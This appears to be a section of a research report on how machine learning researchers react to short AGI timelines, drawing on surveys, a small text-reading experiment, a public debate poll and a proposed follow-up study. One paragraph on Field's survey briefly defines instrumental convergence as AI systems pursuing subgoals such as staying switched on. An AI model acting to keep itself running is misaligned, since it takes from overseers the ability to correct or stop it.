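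No published study appears to have compared how a single year, a probability and a range affect trust in AI forecasters. The results on warnings and road salting both favour giving a probability, but LeClerc's students saw a new probability every night and soon learned how often frost followed. Someone who hears "20% by 2027" sees only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell whether 20% was right.

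Careful wording also protects a speaker only if other people repeat it. The IPCC gave a range, but the public heard "12 years". *AI 2027* came from forecasters with medians of 2028 and 2031, but readers remembered the title. Researchers could measure the damage to credibility by asking a panel of people, before the end of 2027, how much they trust these forecasters and asking the same people again in January 2028.

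## How machine learning researchers respond to short timelines

No published study appears to have randomly varied the date in a warning about advanced AI and tested the effect on machine learning researchers. The experiments that varied the date recruited students or members of the public, and researchers could react quite differently. They might find a near date such as 2029 absurd because they see AI systems fail every day, or reasonable because they have watched those systems improve up close.

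The closest thing to a direct test of how machine learning researchers respond to short timelines is a small experiment in which Severin Field gave AI experts one of four texts each, including one set in the near future. Most other evidence comes from surveys of what researchers expect and interviews about why they do or don't worry.

### Forecasts that depend on the question

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers, as a group, gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. That survey covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 researchers from those two gave similar answers to researchers from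 the other four, so the added venues probably don't explain the shift. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely cause.

Researchers hadn't always revised their forecasts so quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey, led by Baobao Zhang, that also put the 50% point at 2060. Some respondents had answered a similar survey in 2016, and their forecasts hadn't changed significantly since.

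Grace and colleagues asked other researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, about 69 years later than the date for tasks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The two dates ought to be close, since jobs consist largely of tasks. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, which may have reminded them of what machines still couldn't do. The change of wording moved the forecast by more than twice the 30 years between 2029 and 2059.

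The format of the question also affects the dates researchers give. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the researchers to say in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for high-level machine intelligence). In these surveys, probabilities usually imply later dates than answers in years. Zhang and colleagues saw an effect of format in 2019 and left the explanation to future research.

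A later survey shows that the difference isn't always a simple shift. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel. That is a different subject from how capable AI will be, but the researchers used the same two formats. These are the median answers from May 2024:

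| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers made advanced AI sound more likely within the next decade, but less likely by the end of the century, when they gave probabilities than when they named years. They gave a 25% chance by 2034, while a straight line between the years they named for 10% and 50% gives only 18%. A line between their two probabilities reaches 50% in about 2071, 21 years after the year they named. People who named years couldn't answer "never", which may account for some of the difference at the end of the century. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two formats, or between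 researchers and the public.

These effects come from questions, and a date in an article may affect researchers differently. Still, the effects suggest that many researchers have no single date in mind to compare with the one they read. A researcher could find "2050" too early and "a 25% chance within ten years" about right, even though both could come from the same forecast.

### Doubts about current methods

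Many researchers doubt that today's methods will ever lead to AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), only 27% of 111 experts agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI.

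Neither figure is a forecast, because a researcher can think that scaling will fail and still expect somebody to find a better method by 2029. In Field's data, people who had more faith in existing methods were less likely to call AGI "too far away to be worth worrying about", but the correlation was only −0.31. It would be much stronger if doubting current methods were the same as expecting a late date.

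A researcher who thinks current AI systems are a dead end will reject both the year and the reasoning in most warnings that mention 2029, because those warnings extrapolate from the progress of current systems. The same researcher has less to object to in a date of 2059, which leaves time for several new methods.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more, since they use models before the public does. They may also have joined those companies because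 they already expected rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in it.

### How researchers talk about time

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented them with standard arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and asked what they thought. Field later used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, then turned the nine most common ideas into survey statements. One was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so researchers were already commonly raising this objection before anyone tested how they respond to a specific date.

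Most of the people who answered Field's survey were academics, and many had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answers to three of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
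|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% therefore agreed with both, which suggests that researchers can take the risk seriously without expecting AGI soon. Perhaps they had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI, or thought that somebody in the field should worry even if most people needn't.

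Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% responded. Those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. The column for safety researchers covers about ten people, most recruited through an AI safety fellowship.

Field also asked how well people knew various concepts. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. People who knew these concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

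Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Scepticism is at least as likely to cause the unfamiliarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read safety research. The correlations were also weak, with none stronger than 0.30, so most of the variation in researchers' beliefs had other causes.

Familiarity with two AI safety concepts, the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, did not correlate significantly with thinking AGI was too distant to worry about. Familiarity with Markov random fields, a statistical model taught in advanced machine learning courses, did correlate with that view (0.28), so people with more technical training were slightly more likely to hold it. That fits the idea that knowing how AI works makes early dates harder to believe. But safety researchers were less familiar with Markov random fields and also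 thought AGI was closer, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between them and everyone else.

### An experiment with four texts

Halfway through the survey, Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts. The first was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted very rapid progress towards AGI. Field chose it as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The second, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explained why an AI's goals might conflict with ours. The third was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The fourth, the control, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

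The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading, including the one about AGI being too far away. If a near-future scenario makes researchers feel that AGI is closer, agreement with that statement should have fallen most in the Aschenbrenner group. Field found no significant differences between the texts on any statement, and only a slight overall trend towards more concern.

This is weak evidence that early dates don't persuade researchers. The texts differed in author, style and argument as well as timing, so even a clear difference in responses couldn't have been attributed to the date. The experiment was also small. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and groups of that size are only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would lower that to about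 0.6 if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, but Field could still easily have missed a medium effect.

The written comments may be more useful than the averages. Asked what was implausible or problematic about their text, one expert complained, "They extrapolate naively from a graph", and noted that trends can plateau. Another compared the argument to old predictions that computers would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. A third wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Field selected these comments, so they don't show how common such views were. But the first two experts objected to how the writer reached the forecast, so a later date based on the same graph would not have satisfied them.

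Russell's text got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing, though the differences were small. That agrees with a pilot study by Gates and Collin Burns, in which 28 machine learning researchers preferred technical materials written by people in their own field. According to Field's summary, they liked the more philosophical materials less. Both results concern what researchers enjoy reading or find convincing, and neither shows a lasting change of mind. They suggest that a researcher would be more open to a short timeline from a colleague who presents data than from a campaigner who doesn't.

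### People who already know the arguments

An event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how familiarity with the topic affects a person's reaction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers 89 audience members who estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, both before and after the event.

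| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The simplest explanation for why the groups familiar with the arguments changed their estimates less is that they had already taken those arguments into account. Greater initial worry doesn't explain it, because all four groups started with similar estimates. A machine learning researcher who has often read predictions of AGI by 2029 would have just as little reason to react to another one.

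The result for experts is fragile because it depends on ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates. Even if a quarter of all such experts would raise theirs after an event like this, there is about a 6% chance that a group of ten would include none of them. "Expert" here means someone who claimed expert-level exposure to arguments about AI risk, which isn't the same as expertise in machine learning, so a campaigner could qualify and a computer vision specialist might not.

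There was also no control group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. That pressure could have been stronger for newcomers, which would produce the same pattern as real persuasion. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and people shaken by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

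The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while the researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% on a very similar question. Because the question covered "future AI advances" in general, the results can't show whether anyone's expected date changed.

### What technical knowledge does to an early date

On one view, researchers are the hardest audience to persuade with an early date. They know that a model can do well on an exam and then fail at a simple task phrased in an unfamiliar way, and that an impressive demonstration may have taken many attempts. If a near event makes people ask how it would happen, as construal-level theory implies, researchers can ask harder questions than anyone else. Many will conclude that the writer either doesn't understand the technology or has something to sell. In the model of disbelief with reliable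 and unreliable speakers, that would also make them less likely to believe the writer's later claims about safety.

One view is that machine learning researchers are the best audience for short timelines, because they have seen how quickly previous limits disappeared. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. One signatory, who has worked in AI for a decade, reports being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances". People who sign such statements aren't typical of the field, but someone who has repeatedly underestimated progress has good reason to take the next short timeline seriously.

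Knowing more facts doesn't fully explain which of the two views a researcher holds. In April 2026, the best AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert three hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little under six doublings of that length. If the length doubles every four to seven months, AI systems would complete month-long software projects at the same rate in roughly two to three and a half years, by 2028 or 2029. A researcher who trusts the trend can therefore arrive at an early date without being persuaded by a campaigner.

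A sceptic can accept every number in that calculation and still expect AGI decades later. Performance on software tasks with a clear test of success may be a poor guide to how well AI could run a hospital ward, and the last doublings may be harder than the first. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a crucial disagreement between Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, about whether benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards human-level AI. In the same survey, people who expected such AI by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected it later.

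Technical evidence should therefore make an early date more believable only to some researchers. Another benchmark record would impress those who think benchmarks measure real ability, but to persuade someone with Erdil's view, a writer would need evidence about ordinary work, such as what happened when a company gave an AI system a whole job for several months.

### Limits that have moved since 2022

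Most of the research on how machine learning researchers react to short timelines is already dated because the field has changed so fast. Gates began the interviews in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That summer, forecasters were still surprised by how well language models did on competition math problems. Even in Field's survey, published in January 2025, one expert thought that language models "lack depth and the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge".

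AI has progressed faster in mathematics than most machine learning researchers expected. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd (2026) compares this and other forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). That proof, which has a computer-checked version, came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

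Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, who followed AI closely, were divided on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

Models also completed three-hour software tasks months earlier than most of the panel had forecast. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, Todd had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. By September, the best score was 94%.

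Researchers who rejected early dates because language models couldn't reason can therefore no longer use that argument. Early dates must also sound much less strange to mathematicians than they did in 2024 under Field's definition of AGI, which only requires outdoing the best scientists at research. Researchers may even trust company leaders more. According to Todd, these leaders were the main group whose forecasts had been too optimistic, and only by a little. What they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

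Other reasons to doubt short timelines remain. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic growth so far, and proving theorems isn't the same as replacing most workers. A researcher who thought in 2022 that AI would struggle with messy physical jobs can still think so. The objection to extrapolating from trends also doesn't depend on AI having any particular limit, although people who raised it against recent trends in mathematics were wrong.

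Researchers' opinions appear to be shifting. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up research. The same month, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Neither report shows that an early date changed anybody's mind. Researchers may want to slow down because of what they have seen models do, and may want the same even if no warning mentioned a year. But reactions from 2022, or even 2024, are a poor guide to how researchers would respond today to a forecast of 2029.

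### How to test it

A useful experiment would vary the date and the technical evidence separately, because researchers seem to care so much about where a forecast comes from. Each participant would read one of four short texts. The date would be 2029 or 2059, as in the two constructed messages about AI that can replace most human workers. Both versions would be true, since experts' forecasts are that far apart, and the experimenters wouldn't have to deceive anybody. Half the texts would continue with a paragraph of evidence, and the other half with a paragraph of the same length on an unrelated topic in computing. The evidence might be:

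In April 2026, the best AI systems succeeded at 80% of software tasks that take an expert three hours. Most forecasters had not expected this before the end of the year. The same systems still make mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid.

The last sentence matters because researchers know about the failures and may distrust a writer who leaves them out. All four texts would end with the original messages' sentences about control and safety tests.

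At least a week before reading anything, participants would say when they expect AI that can replace most human workers. The gap is meant to make them feel less need to stick to their first answer. Because the question's format changes the answer, the experimenters should use the same format for everyone, such as asking for the probability that this AI exists by 2030, 2040 and 2060, and should let people answer "never".

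After reading, participants would answer separate questions about the date and the writer, because someone can reject 2029 and still think the writer is competent, or accept it and suspect a financial motive. The experimenters would measure belief in the date by repeating the forecast questions and asking how plausible the stated year is. They could measure trust by asking how well informed and how honest the writer seems, then presenting a second claim by the same writer on a technical subject the participant doesn't know. If the early date makes that claim less convincing, as surprising remarks did in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, it has reduced trust in the writer on other subjects too. Questions about perceived risk and support for safety tests would come last.

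The sample needs to be much larger than Field's. By the same power calculation as for the experiment on job losses, and with equal groups, these are the smallest effects (in standard deviations) that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| People who finish | Effect of the date | Difference between its effects with and without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
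| 1,200 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2,400 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

About 1,200 people would be a reasonable target. For outcomes that participants also rated beforehand, such as their forecast, a correlation of 0.7 between the two answers would lower the figures in that row to about 0.12 and 0.23. Field got responses from 10% of the people emailed, and 22% of respondents dropped out before the end. At those rates, the experimenters would need to invite about 15,300 researchers, which is a large number but realistic, given that Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses in 2023. They could also add the texts to the AI Impacts survey, which already assigns question formats at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

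If researchers are influenced more by what they know of AI's failures than by what they know of its pace of progress, the 2029 texts should lower their trust in the writer, and a paragraph of benchmark results should do little to restore it. If the pace influences them more, they should find 2029 more believable with that evidence than without it, and should trust its writer about as much as the writer who gave 2059. Each could be true of different researchers, so the experimenters should decide in advance to compare those who had given AI of this kind at least a 20% chance by 2030 with those who had given it less, and company researchers with academics. With 1,200 people, comparing date effects between two equal halves of the sample would reveal only fairly large differences, because the comparison has the same precision as the last column of the table.
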